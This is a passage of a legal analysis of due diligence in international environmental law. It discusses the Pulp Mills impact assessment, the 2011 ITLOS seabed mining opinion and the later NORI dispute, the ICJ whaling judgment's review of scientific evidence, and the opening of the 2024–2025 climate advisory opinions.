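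The Court's examination of Uruguay's assessment gives some support to this criticism. Botnia had modelled the river's flow in two dimensions. Argentina used a three-dimensional model and about a year of sonar measurements at different depths, which mattered because the river sometimes stagnates or flows backwards near the mill. The Court saw no need to examine which method was sound. Argentina also complained that the assessment had ignored other sites. In response, the Court relied partly on a September 2006 study, completed after Uruguay had authorised the mill, which reported that Botnia had compared four locations in 2003. The study is reasonable evidence that Botnia made the comparison, but it does not show how thorough the comparison was.

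Paragraph 205 of the Pulp Mills judgment also requires due diligence in conducting the assessment and ties its content to the size of the project and the likely harm. A study of a large pulp mill that ignored wastewater should fail that test. It is uncertain how much more the test requires, because the Court did not reject an assessment that a state had completed on time in either its 2010 or 2015 judgment. Continuous monitoring is a further safeguard because measurements can reveal a bad forecast, but by then the plant is running and changes are more expensive.

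States can set the minimum content of an environmental impact assessment by treaty. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina relied on the 1991 Espoo Convention, sponsored by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but neither Argentina nor Uruguay was a party to it. A more recent example is the 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the high seas treaty), which reached the required sixty ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

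| | Customary law | Espoo Convention | High seas treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a state must assess | The activity risks significant harm across a border | A listed activity is likely to have a significant adverse impact across a border | The activity may cause substantial pollution of, or significant and harmful changes to, the marine environment |
| Minimum content | None specified | Includes alternatives where appropriate, likely impacts, methods, and gaps in knowledge | Includes baseline conditions, likely impacts, alternatives and uncertainties |
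| Public consultation | The Court found no such duty in the texts that Argentina cited | People in the affected state must have opportunities equivalent to those in the state of origin | States must notify and consult the public |
| After approval | Continuous monitoring where necessary | The states concerned decide, if one of them asks, whether to carry out a follow-up study | States must monitor authorised activities and report on their effects |

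The Espoo rules would have addressed several of Argentina's complaints. The convention lists large pulp mills and requires an assessment to disclose its methods and assumptions, so Uruguay would have had to explain its choice of river model. The state of origin still makes the final decision, and it must take due account of the assessment but may approve a harmful project.

The high seas treaty also leaves the decision to the state that controls the activity, but sets more detailed rules for the preliminary check. A state must screen an activity if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". If the state decides that no full assessment is needed, it must publish the information behind that decision, and other parties can register their concerns.

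## The 2011 seabed mining opinion and a standard that changes with knowledge

Mining on the international seabed has its own legal system, separate from the high seas treaty and older than it. In 2011, judges had to decide how closely a state must supervise a private company operating under that system. They stated that precautions that are good enough now may not be good enough later, a point the International Law Commission had made only in a commentary.

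### Why a mining company needs a state

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares its minerals the common heritage of mankind, so no state can claim them. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there. Most interest has been in polymetallic nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper and cobalt.

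Because the Convention binds states and not companies, a private company needs a state to sponsor it, though no state is obliged to do so. The sponsor must be the state of the company's nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, the company needs that state's sponsorship too.

In 2008 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) to explore for nodules. Tonga sponsored a similar application by Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Nauru could not mine the deep sea itself and had assumed that it could limit its legal risks as a sponsor. In March 2010 it proposed that the Authority ask for an advisory opinion on those risks. Nauru argued that a state that allows a mine on land generally risks only what it already has, but that a sponsor "may potentially face losing more than it actually has".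 The Authority's council replaced Nauru's specific questions with three general ones about sponsors' obligations, their liability and the measures they must take.

The questions went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) was the Chamber's first decision, and it was unanimous.

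### What "responsibility to ensure" means

Article 139 of the Convention gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that activities in the Area comply with its rules. The Chamber held in paragraph 110 that this is an obligation of conduct, although read literally it sounds like a guarantee. A sponsoring state must use adequate means and make its best possible efforts to get the contractor to comply, but it does not breach the obligation every time the contractor breaks a rule.

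The judges saw "ensure" as a common compromise in treaties. They reasoned that it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every violation by a private company, but unsatisfactory to rely only on the ordinary rule that private conduct is not the state's conduct. The French and Spanish texts support this reading because they use *veiller à* and *velar*, verbs that suggest watching over something.

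Paragraph 110 also requires a sponsor "to do the utmost", but the Chamber then held that a sponsor's measures need only be "reasonably appropriate". The first standard is stricter, since a government can nearly always do something more. The second comes from the Convention and is easier for a court to apply. Under it, the sponsor must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures that are reasonable and not arbitrary. A private agreement between the sponsor and the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may not be able to see it.

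In paragraph 117, the Chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures once considered sufficiently diligent may become "not diligent enough" in light of new scientific or technological knowledge. The standard also rises with risk. The Chamber considered prospecting, a preliminary search without exclusive rights, generally less risky than exploration, which can include testing mining equipment. It considered exploitation, or commercial mining, riskier still. Different minerals may also require different standards, though the Chamber did not rank them.

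Suppose a company spends several years sampling the seabed, and the state sponsoring it checks on it by reading an annual report. That may be enough until the company starts testing a machine that scrapes up nodules and stirs up sediment. The state would then need to supervise the company more closely because the risk has grown. If researchers later find that the sediment drifts much further than expected, the state may have to do more again, even though the company is using the same machine in the same place.

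The Chamber repeated in its formal reply that the standard may vary over time. It also held that sponsoring states should keep their national measures under review so that they meet current standards (para. 222). A government that passes a sound mining law but never reviews it may therefore fall short, although the judges did not say how often it should do so.

### Obligations that sponsors owe directly

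Sponsors also have what the Chamber called "direct obligations", which are separate from any duty to control the contractor's conduct. They must help the Authority to control mining, apply a precautionary approach and follow best environmental practices. They must also take measures to make money or help available if the Authority issues an emergency order, and allow people who suffer pollution damage to claim compensation in the sponsor's courts.

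The distinction between supervising a contractor and performing a direct obligation matters because the Convention exempts a diligent sponsor from liability for damage that its contractor causes, but not from liability for breaching its own direct obligations. As the Chamber acknowledged, the two are hard to separate, because most of the direct obligations are worded as duties to ensure something, and performing them also counts as evidence of diligence.

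Sponsoring states have both a due diligence obligation and a direct obligation concerning environmental impact assessment. They must use due diligence to make their contractors carry one out, and the Convention and customary law also impose the duty on states directly. The International Court of Justice had recognised the customary duty for cross-border harm in *Pulp Mills* the year before. The Chamber thought the same reasoning might apply to areas that belong to no state. It added that the Authority's regulations and recommendations define the assessment required in the Area more precisely than general international law does.

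### How newer rules changed the reading of older ones

When the Chamber gave its opinion, the Authority had two sets of exploration rules, one issued in 2000 for nodules and a stricter one issued in 2010 for polymetallic sulphides. Polymetallic sulphides are metal-rich deposits that form around hot springs on the seabed.

| | Nodules rules (2000) | Sulphides rules (2010) | What the Chamber concluded for nodules |
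|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution by the sponsor | Required | Required | The duty is binding |
| Precaution in the contractor's standard terms | Not mentioned | Required | The sponsor must impose it through national law |
| Technology and practice | The contractor's terms refer to the "best technology" available to it | Sponsors and contractors must apply "best environmental practices" | Best environmental practices apply here too |

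The Chamber inferred from the 2010 rules that advances in science had convinced the Authority's members that sponsors should follow best environmental practices in general. It then held that the nodules rules should be interpreted in light of this development unless there was a specific reason not to (para. 137).

The Chamber updated the 2000 nodules rules by reference to later rules on a different mineral, without asking what the drafters in 2000 had intended. This went beyond the method in the San Juan River case, where the International Court of Justice presumed that the parties to a treaty had meant a word's meaning to evolve. A government could object that the Authority's members had a chance to amend the nodules rules in 2010 and did not. The objection has some force, but the Authority added best environmental practices to those rules in 2013, which suggests that the judges had correctly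 understood what its members wanted.

### Precaution as part of due diligence

Both sets of rules required sponsors to apply the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is not binding, but the Authority's rules made the principle an obligation.

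In paragraph 131, the Seabed Disputes Chamber held that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence and applies even where the International Seabed Authority's regulations do not. To be diligent, a sponsoring state must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when scientific evidence about an activity's effects is insufficient.

A sponsoring state may have to act on a danger that scientists have not confirmed, so it cannot always defend inaction by citing scientific uncertainty. This does not conflict with the Danube judgment, which rejected uncertain fears only as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

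The Chamber did not say what a sponsor must do about a plausible risk, and paragraph 131 does not automatically require a ban. If a few studies suggest that mining noise harms whales and others find no effect, a sponsor might reasonably require measurements and a small trial before it supports full-scale mining. Paragraph 131 also leaves unclear how serious the possible harm must be, because it does not repeat Principle 15's condition of serious or irreversible damage.

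The Chamber had little precedent for making precaution part of due diligence. It relied on a 1999 order about southern bluefin tuna, in which the Tribunal had told the parties to act with "prudence and caution" but had not mentioned the precautionary approach by name. The judges also did not declare that precaution was already customary law, only that there was a trend in that direction. Including it in due diligence made it binding on sponsoring states without the judges having to settle that question.

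### No lower standard for developing states

Nauru was concerned that a small state could not afford the liability. The Chamber rejected the solution of expecting less of developing states, for a textual reason and a practical one. The textual reason was that the Convention promotes the interests of developing states "as specifically provided for" in its part on the Area, for example by reserving mining sites for them. Its general provisions on sponsors' responsibilities and liability do not give them easier terms.

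The practical reason was that companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get lighter regulation. The Chamber warned against sponsoring states "of convenience" (para. 159), echoing the "flags of convenience" that shipowners use to avoid strict rules. A sponsoring state's environmental laws must be at least as strict as the Authority's rules.

*Deep Seabed Mining* (Poisel 2012) concludes, broadly correctly, that the opinion sets the highest standards of due diligence for all sponsors, developed or developing, but it leaves out an exception. Principle 15 requires states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so the Chamber accepted that this requirement may be stricter for developed states. Its strictness depends on a given state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field, not simply on whether the state is rich or poor.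 The exception does not extend to best environmental practices.

The exception allowing precaution to vary with a state's capabilities is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, which holds every sponsor to the same standard of due diligence and treats precaution as part of it. One way to reconcile the two might be to require every sponsor to respond to plausible risks but to expect more sophisticated research from a state with its own oceanographic institutes. The International Law Commission had generally been more lenient toward poorer states, but its articles mostly concern activities on a state's own territory. Sponsoring a seabed mine is voluntary, so it is fairer to expect a sponsoring state to have the means to supervise it.

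### When a sponsor has to pay

The Chamber rejected strict liability, which would have made sponsors pay for damage even if they had done nothing wrong. Under the Convention, a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own responsibilities and that failure caused damage. Courts cannot presume that link, so whoever claims compensation must prove it. That could be difficult for damage several kilometres below the surface, because the contractor may hold most of the evidence.

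A sponsoring state is not liable for its contractor's violations if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. Its laws must be in force for as long as the contract is, and without such laws it cannot rely on the exemption.

Suppose a contractor causes damage of 500 million dollars and can pay only 100 million. If the sponsor was diligent, it owes nothing, and the remaining 400 million stays unpaid. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover it. If the damage happened because the sponsor never inspected the contractor, the sponsor could face a claim for that 400 million, since the Chamber set no cap on liability. The opinion was therefore fairly reassuring for Nauru, provided that it could run a competent regulator, but less so for the people and states that might suffer the damage.

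A sponsoring state that breaches its duties without causing damage still commits a wrongful act under customary law, though it owes no compensation under the Convention.

### From miners to fishing boats

In 2013 a commission of seven West African states asked the full Tribunal what obligations a state has when vessels flying its flag fish illegally in other states' waters. In its April 2015 opinion, the Tribunal applied the 2011 reading of "responsibility to ensure", though it acknowledged that a flag state's relationship with a fishing boat is not entirely comparable to a sponsor's relationship with a contractor. A flag state must require its boats to carry proper markings, impose penalties heavy enough to deter violations and remove the profit from them, and investigate when a coastal state reports a boat.

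The Tribunal also held that how often a state's boats fish illegally is irrelevant to whether the state has breached its duty. This follows from an obligation of conduct, but it seems too absolute. If coastal states keep catching boats from the same fleet, that is at least some evidence that the penalties do not work.

An arbitral tribunal applied the same approach in July 2016, in the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. Chinese fishermen had taken endangered sea turtles, corals and giant clams, in some places breaking up reefs with their boats' propellers to reach the clams. China had a law protecting such species, but the arbitrators held that adopting rules is only one part of due diligence. They found China in breach because there was no evidence that it had enforced its rules against these fishermen, and Chinese government ships had escorted some of the boats. The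 arbitrators made no such finding about fishing with dynamite and cyanide, because there was little evidence that it had continued in recent years. China took no part in the case and rejects the award.

These decisions applied the 2011 account of supervision well beyond mining, but neither depended on new knowledge having raised the standard; escorting poachers, for example, would have been careless at any time. The changing standard became more important in 2024, when the Tribunal described the diligence states owe over greenhouse gas emissions as "stringent".

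### Mining licences outside the Authority

NORI and TOML now belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to facilitate seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The United States is not a party to the Convention. The company soon announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The Authority's council reacted by requesting an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and wanted the contractors and their sponsoring states to have an effective opportunity to respond.

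NORI sued the Authority in June 2026, alleging a breach of due process and asking the judges to protect its exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July (Terra Daily, *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*). TOML brought a parallel case. On 18 July the Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow its legal framework, including due process, in both the inquiry and the contract extension (ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026)), but the Chamber did not suspend the inquiry (Hong (2026), *Before Exploitation Begins*). The Authority extended the disputed exploration contract later that month (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*).

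The orders are provisional and protect the contractors' procedural rights, so they do not settle what Nauru and Tonga must do. Under the 2011 opinion, Nauru must make its best efforts to ensure that NORI complies with its contract and the Convention. Nauru does not sponsor the American subsidiary and is not responsible for supervising it. But if NORI broke its contract by helping that subsidiary to mine outside the system, Nauru would have to show what it did to prevent this. Because the American plan has been public since 2025, Nauru could hardly claim that it had no warning. The group is Canadian-owned, with contractors in Nauru and Tonga and an application in Washington. This is close to the situation that worried the Chamber in 2011, although foreign ownership does not prove that either sponsor is lax.

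Unlike a sponsoring state, the United States would be licensing the mining without having accepted a sponsor's treaty duties. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that prevention, due diligence and prior impact assessment still bind it as customary law, and that leaving the Authority out concentrates responsibility on the licensing state. The argument is persuasive on impact assessment, since both the International Court of Justice and the Chamber have treated that duty as customary. It is harder to say what else diligence would require. Mathlouthi would use the Authority's rules as evidence of the customary standard, but the rules for commercial mining do not exist yet, and RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that negotiations will continue into 2027.

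The US ocean agency, NOAA, has certified the company's exploration application. Conservation groups sued in September 2026, alleging that the agency had not published studies of the likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Mathlouthi suggests that the Authority's council could ask the Chamber for another advisory opinion. The request would not need US consent, but the opinion would not bind the United States.

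## Whaling in the Antarctic and how courts judge scientific evidence

A government may rely on scientific work, such as an impact assessment or a monitoring programme, to show that it was careful. A court then has to decide whether that work was good enough, although few judges are scientists. In 2014, the International Court of Justice examined a research programme in unusual detail when it ruled on Australia's challenge to Japan's whaling in the Antarctic.

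Australia argued that Japan's own whaling did not qualify for a treaty exception for scientific research. This was not a due diligence case, because Australia did not accuse Japan of failing to control someone else's harmful activity. It is still relevant because the Court reviewed whether the design of a scientific programme was reasonable for its stated aims, and a court could ask the same about an impact assessment that a state offers as proof of diligence.

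### The exception for research

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which member governments set catch limits. In 1982 the IWC voted to reduce the limits for commercial whaling to zero, a ban known as the moratorium. But Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The article also allows them to sell the meat.

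According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986. In the first season the moratorium bound it, Japan launched a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed in November 2005. It aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition among whale species, track changes in whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales.

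Australia sued Japan in May 2010. New Zealand intervened, and its agent was Penelope Ridings, who is now the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence. The Court held, by twelve votes to four, that Japan's permits for JARPA II did not fall within Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and grant no more for that programme.

The Court held that the moratorium covers all whaling outside Article VIII except aboriginal subsistence whaling, so it left open whether JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. Japan lost because of the programme's content. The Court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its research plan to the IWC's Scientific Committee for review.

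### The test of reasonableness

Paragraph 67 of the judgment sets out two questions: whether the programme involves scientific research, and whether the killing of whales, as the state planned and carried it out, is "reasonable in relation to achieving" the programme's stated aims. Cannizzaro (2016) reads this as a double standard of review.

On the first question, Australia had proposed four criteria for scientific research, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The Court rejected them because they described well-conceived research rather than interpreting the treaty. It offered no definition of its own and accepted that JARPA II, which collected and analysed data systematically, was broadly scientific research.

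The second question decided the case. The Court called the test objective, meaning the answer did not depend on what Japan believed or on its officials' private motives. The Court would not judge the scientific merit of Japan's aims or ask whether the programme was the best possible way to achieve them. But it expected Japan, which had granted the permits, to explain the basis for its decision.

### Why the programme failed the test

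The Court accepted that researchers cannot examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it, so killing whales was not unreasonable in itself. However, Japan had barely considered whether it could kill fewer. When a judge asked what study Japan had made of non-lethal methods before setting its targets, Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised opposing views within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, written after JARPA II had started. It dealt with the earlier programme and called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

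The IWC had recommended that governments consider non-lethal methods. Its recommendations are not binding, but Japan accepted that it had to give them due regard. Australia's experts also testified that non-lethal techniques had advanced significantly over twenty years, and the Court thought a plan for extensive killing should have included an analysis of whether Japan could use them. The judgment comes closest here to the evolving standard of due diligence, because this reasoning means a justification written in 1997 may be out of date by 2005.

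The next problem was the number of whales.

| | Minke | Fin | Humpback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly target at the end of JARPA | 400, plus or minus 10 per cent | None | None |
| Yearly target under JARPA II | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 50, after two trial years at 10 | 50, after two trial years at zero |
| Period for detecting changes | 6 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Actual catch | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012-13 | 18 over seven seasons | None |

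To set these targets, Japan's scientists listed what they wanted to measure, such as the age at which whales mature or the proportion of mature females that are pregnant. They then used a standard equation to calculate how many whales each measurement required. The answer depended heavily on how small a change they wanted to detect and how many years they allowed, because a slight change over a short period is hard to distinguish from chance. The plan's figures for minke pregnancy, assuming a starting rate of 90 per cent, show the effect:

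| Rate of decline to detect | Whales needed per year over 6 years | Whales needed per year over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |

Australia disputed the values Japan had chosen for the equation, but not the equation itself. These choices consistently led to a total of about 850 minke whales, and the plan hardly explained them, except arguably for the measurement of age at maturity. Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist and expert witness for Australia, testified that a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this. The Court thought the lack of explanation supported Australia's theory that Japan had picked the total first and then chosen values to fit it.

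The plan was also inconsistent. Japan said it needed more minke whales than before because it was now modelling competition among three species. Yet it planned to review the programme after six years, although it allowed 12 years to detect changes in two of those species. By its own calculations, it needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a given change in age at maturity, but it set the target for each species at 50. Japan was therefore using fin and humpback whales to justify a larger minke catch, while planning to take too few fins and humpbacks to learn what it wanted to know.

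Japan had also started JARPA II before the Scientific Committee completed its final review of JARPA in December 2006. Japan said it did this to keep the data continuous. The Court replied that Japan could have done so by keeping to JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales during the two trial years, instead of taking 853 in the first.

Japan blamed the low catches on a ship fire, sabotage by anti-whaling activists and, for humpbacks, a request from the IWC's chair. The Court thought sabotage might explain part of the shortfall, but minke catches had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. Missing a target does not make research unscientific, since a fire can disrupt any expedition. Japan did more damage to its case by keeping the same aims and targets every year and by telling the Court that smaller catches could still produce useful results if the research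 took longer or was less precise. Both made it harder to believe that Japan had ever needed 850 whales.

JARPA II had no end date either. Japan argued that monitoring an ecosystem requires continuing research, but the Court thought a timetable with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. By the time of the case, the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's objectives. The Court also expected more cooperation with other Antarctic researchers. The short list of publications is weaker evidence than the unexplained targets, because the main results were not due until the six-year and 12-year periods had ended.

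The Court based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole and did not rank these failings. This makes the judgment harder to apply to other programmes, because nobody can tell which failing would have been enough on its own.

### The dissenters' objection

The dissenting judges came from Japan, France, Morocco and Somalia. Hisashi Owada of Japan objected most fully to the Court's handling of science. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014), he argued that a court of law is not qualified to say what counts as scientific research and should not pretend to be.

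Owada also thought the majority had misused its test. Near the end of the hearings, Japan had agreed that a state's decision must be "objectively reasonable". Japan took this test from a 2008 ruling by the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in a dispute connected with the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. Under that ruling, WTO judges may ask whether a government's risk assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable science, which can be a minority view, but they may not make their own assessment. Owada wrote that the majority had used the test for the opposite purpose, examining the design of JARPA II piece by piece and substituting its own view.

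Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, argued that reviewing the design was a task for the Scientific Committee. He complained that the majority had called the samples unreasonably large without saying what size would be reasonable or how to calculate it. He also found it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research but not be "for purposes of" scientific research. Sebutinde, in *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde*, accepted that governments must use their discretion reasonably and voted with the majority on the permits. But she too had doubts about the Court's role, and Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* quotes her view that the question was "more suited to scientists rather than lawyers".

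The majority replied that it did not "second-guess" scientific judgments and asked only whether Japan had shown a reasonable basis for its numbers. When the experts disagreed about whether ear plugs reliably show a whale's age, it treated this as a matter of scientific opinion and did not resolve it. It also declined to say whether a six-year research period was better than a 12-year one.

This answer is convincing on the sample sizes. A judge does not need to know the ideal number of fin whales to see that Japan's target of 50 was below the 131 its own scientists calculated. The paradox is also fairly simple to resolve, because a programme can collect real data and still kill more animals than its research requires. But the majority had less basis for calling the scientific output limited, since it set no standard for how much a programme of this kind should publish.

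Leaving the review to the Scientific Committee would in practice have made Japan the judge of its own programme. The Committee can comment on a permit but cannot forbid one, and it generally does not adopt a majority view when its members disagree. In 2005, 63 of its 195 members refused to take part in the review of JARPA II because the review of JARPA was not finished.

Owada and Yusuf disagreed about whether the convention had evolved. Yusuf thought the Court should have considered whether the moratorium and later whale sanctuaries had narrowed the research exception. Owada thought that interpreting the convention to reflect new attitudes to whales would alter the rules states had accepted in 1946. The majority called the convention "an evolving instrument" but held that the IWC's decisions cannot change its object and purpose. It also held that resolutions adopted without Japan's support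 were not an agreement on what Article VIII means.

### How judges learn the science

In the Pulp Mills case, several scientists addressed the Court as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argued that this had prevented the Court from fully considering the facts. The two judges thought the Court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. They also criticised the use of "experts fantômes", or phantom experts, whom judges consult privately and whose mistakes the parties therefore cannot correct. Even the majority said it would have found the scientists more useful as expert witnesses.

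The procedure in the whaling case was better. Australia called Mangel and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme, and Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian professor. The experts submitted written statements before the hearings, where opposing lawyers cross-examined them and judges asked questions. *ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling* (2015) describes the fact-finding as more robust than it had sometimes been in the past.

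Walløe's testimony shows why the change mattered. He supported Japan on several points, including the rough size of the minke target. But he said the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived", partly because most of those whales live north of the research area. He called the six-year period arbitrary and acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. The Court could therefore criticise the plan on points Japan's own expert had conceded, without choosing between rival scientists. It did not hear from the scientists who designed JARPA II, who could have explained it best.

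Experts chosen by the parties may still be partisan. Article 50 of its Statute lets the Court appoint its own, as it did in the Corfu Channel case, when it sent naval experts to the Albanian coast. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* urged the Court to use this power in Pulp Mills, because an independent report would make the technical evaluation more transparent and give the parties more confidence in it. The Court has since used the power occasionally. In 2016 it appointed two experts to examine the coast around the mouth of the San Juan River, in a boundary case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and in 2020 it appointed four to help calculate what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Lima, the Court continuously refined its procedure from Pulp Mills to the whaling case and the 2016 appointments.

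Other courts are less experienced in assessing scientific evidence. *The Use of Scientific Experts in Environmental Cases before the European Court* quotes Tim Eicke, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, who wrote in a climate case that the court's working practices did not include detailed engagement with such evidence.

Court-appointed experts are most useful for facts that anyone with the right skills can check, such as the position of a coastline. They would have helped less with JARPA II, because an independent biologist could have recalculated the sample sizes but not explained why Japan chose them. Judges can also rely on a standing scientific panel, as the International Court of Justice did with the IPCC in its climate opinion. This is easier when governments accept the panel's findings. The IWC's Scientific Committee was too divided to settle the dispute over JARPA II.

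### Who has to prove what

A party that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. In Pulp Mills, Argentina argued that the precautionary approach shifted this burden to Uruguay, but the Court disagreed.

In the whaling case, missing evidence counted against Japan, the defending state. The Court held that the evidence "does not establish" that the design of JARPA II was reasonable. Owada objected that Australia should have had to prove the design unreasonable. He cited the Court's 2009 judgment on the San Juan River, which required a state challenging its neighbour's regulations to provide concrete and specific facts.

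Owada had a point, because the Court did not explain why its 2009 approach should not apply. One possible reason is that Japan relied on an exception to rules that would otherwise have prohibited its whaling, whereas Nicaragua was regulating its own river. Another is that only Japan knew how it had chosen its numbers. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court had likewise made it easier for Britain to prove its case because Albania controlled the evidence.

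In a due diligence case, the claimant would still normally have to prove negligence. But a court could follow the whaling judgment in asking the government to explain its decisions, and could draw conclusions if the government had no explanation. This would help a state that suspects its neighbour's impact assessment was superficial but has seen only the final report.

### What this kind of review can detect

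Judges can notice when a government has no reasons for a choice or keeps changing them. Japan first said that it chose the six-year period for minke whales because it needed at least three sets of data from each area. At the hearings it said that the period matched the programme's own six-year review, then withdrew that explanation and said that the period matched the review of the IWC's method for setting catch limits. The Court considered the inconsistency a problem, though it did not find that six years was too short.

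Judges can also detect a mismatch between aims and methods. Suppose a government says it is monitoring a lake for a pesticide that farmers use only in spring, but it takes all its samples in autumn. A court could find this unreasonable without deciding how best to measure pesticides. If one expert recommended weekly samples at five places and another monthly samples at twenty, and both gave sound reasons, the court would have no legal basis for preferring either.

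A review of reasons may also miss a programme with a bad purpose and a well-written plan. A government that decided on a number first could hire better statisticians to justify it. The test in paragraph 67 has another weakness: it measures a programme against aims the state itself chose, and modest aims are easier to meet. Due diligence is less exposed to this problem because the primary rule sets the aim. A government that has to find out whether a factory threatens its neighbour's river cannot satisfy the rule by studying something easier.

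Japan redesigned its programme after the judgment. The new plan, NEWREP-A, set a target of 333 minke whales a year for 12 years and dropped the killing of fin and humpback whales. The Fisheries Agency of Japan maintained that the plan took due account of the judgment. An expert panel that reviewed the plan for the IWC in 2015 found that Japan had still not demonstrated the need to kill whales, but Japan began the hunt that December. Two months earlier, it had excluded disputes over living marine resources from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which made it much harder to bring another case like Australia's. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic in 2019, when it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

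## The climate advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts gave advisory opinions on what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions. Climate change is a difficult case for due diligence because every state contributes to the harm and none can prevent it alone. The courts still applied the standard, and the International Court of Justice listed its elements.

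### Who asked the courts

Small island states drove two of the three requests. Cheigh's *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2024) explains that the Commission of Small Island States requested an opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The request to the International Court of Justice grew out of a campaign that Pacific island students began in 2019. Vanuatu's government took it to the UN General Assembly, which put the questions to the Court in 2023. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026), 96 states and 11 organisations spoke at the hearings, the highest participation in any of the Court's advisory proceedings.

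| | Law of the sea tribunal | Inter-American Court of Human Rights | International Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Commission of Small Island States | Chile and Colombia | UN General Assembly |
| Date | 21 May 2024 | Adopted 29 May 2025, published 3 July | 23 July 2025 |
| Main law applied | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Human rights treaties of the Americas | Climate treaties, custom, law of the sea and human rights |
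| Standard of diligence | Stringent | Enhanced | Stringent |

### The law of the sea tribunal's reasoning

Article 194 of the 1982 Convention obliges states to take all measures necessary to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the marine environment. The Convention does not mention greenhouse gases, but ITLOS (2024) held that greenhouse gas emissions are such pollution.

Some governments argued that Article 194 imposes an obligation of result. The Tribunal replied that the article specifies both conduct and a goal, so the type of obligation depends on whether a state has to reach the goal. It held that a state does not, so the obligation is one of conduct. Private companies and individuals cause most emissions, and the judges thought it unreasonable to hold a diligent state responsible simply because pollution had occurred.

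The Tribunal said that the diligence due depends on scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, the risk of harm, and urgency. Because these factors constantly change, the standard may change too, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber had said in 2011. For greenhouse gases, the Tribunal called the standard "stringent". The best available science showed that harm to the sea was foreseeable and severe, and scientists broadly agreed that warming above 1.5°C would have grave consequences for the sea.

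The Tribunal wrote in paragraph 257 that an obligation of conduct does not depend largely on a state's discretion or necessarily require less effort than an obligation of result. Courts should determine its content objectively, in light of the circumstances, so a government cannot establish its diligence by declaring itself satisfied with its own efforts. States can still choose their means. One government may tax carbon and another may close its coal plants, and both may be diligent.

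The Tribunal also held that a state does not meet its duties under the Convention simply by complying with the Paris Agreement. It added that diligence can be "even more stringent" where pollution affects other states. That distinction is hard to apply to greenhouse gases, which mix throughout the atmosphere wherever they are released.

### A general standard for a general risk

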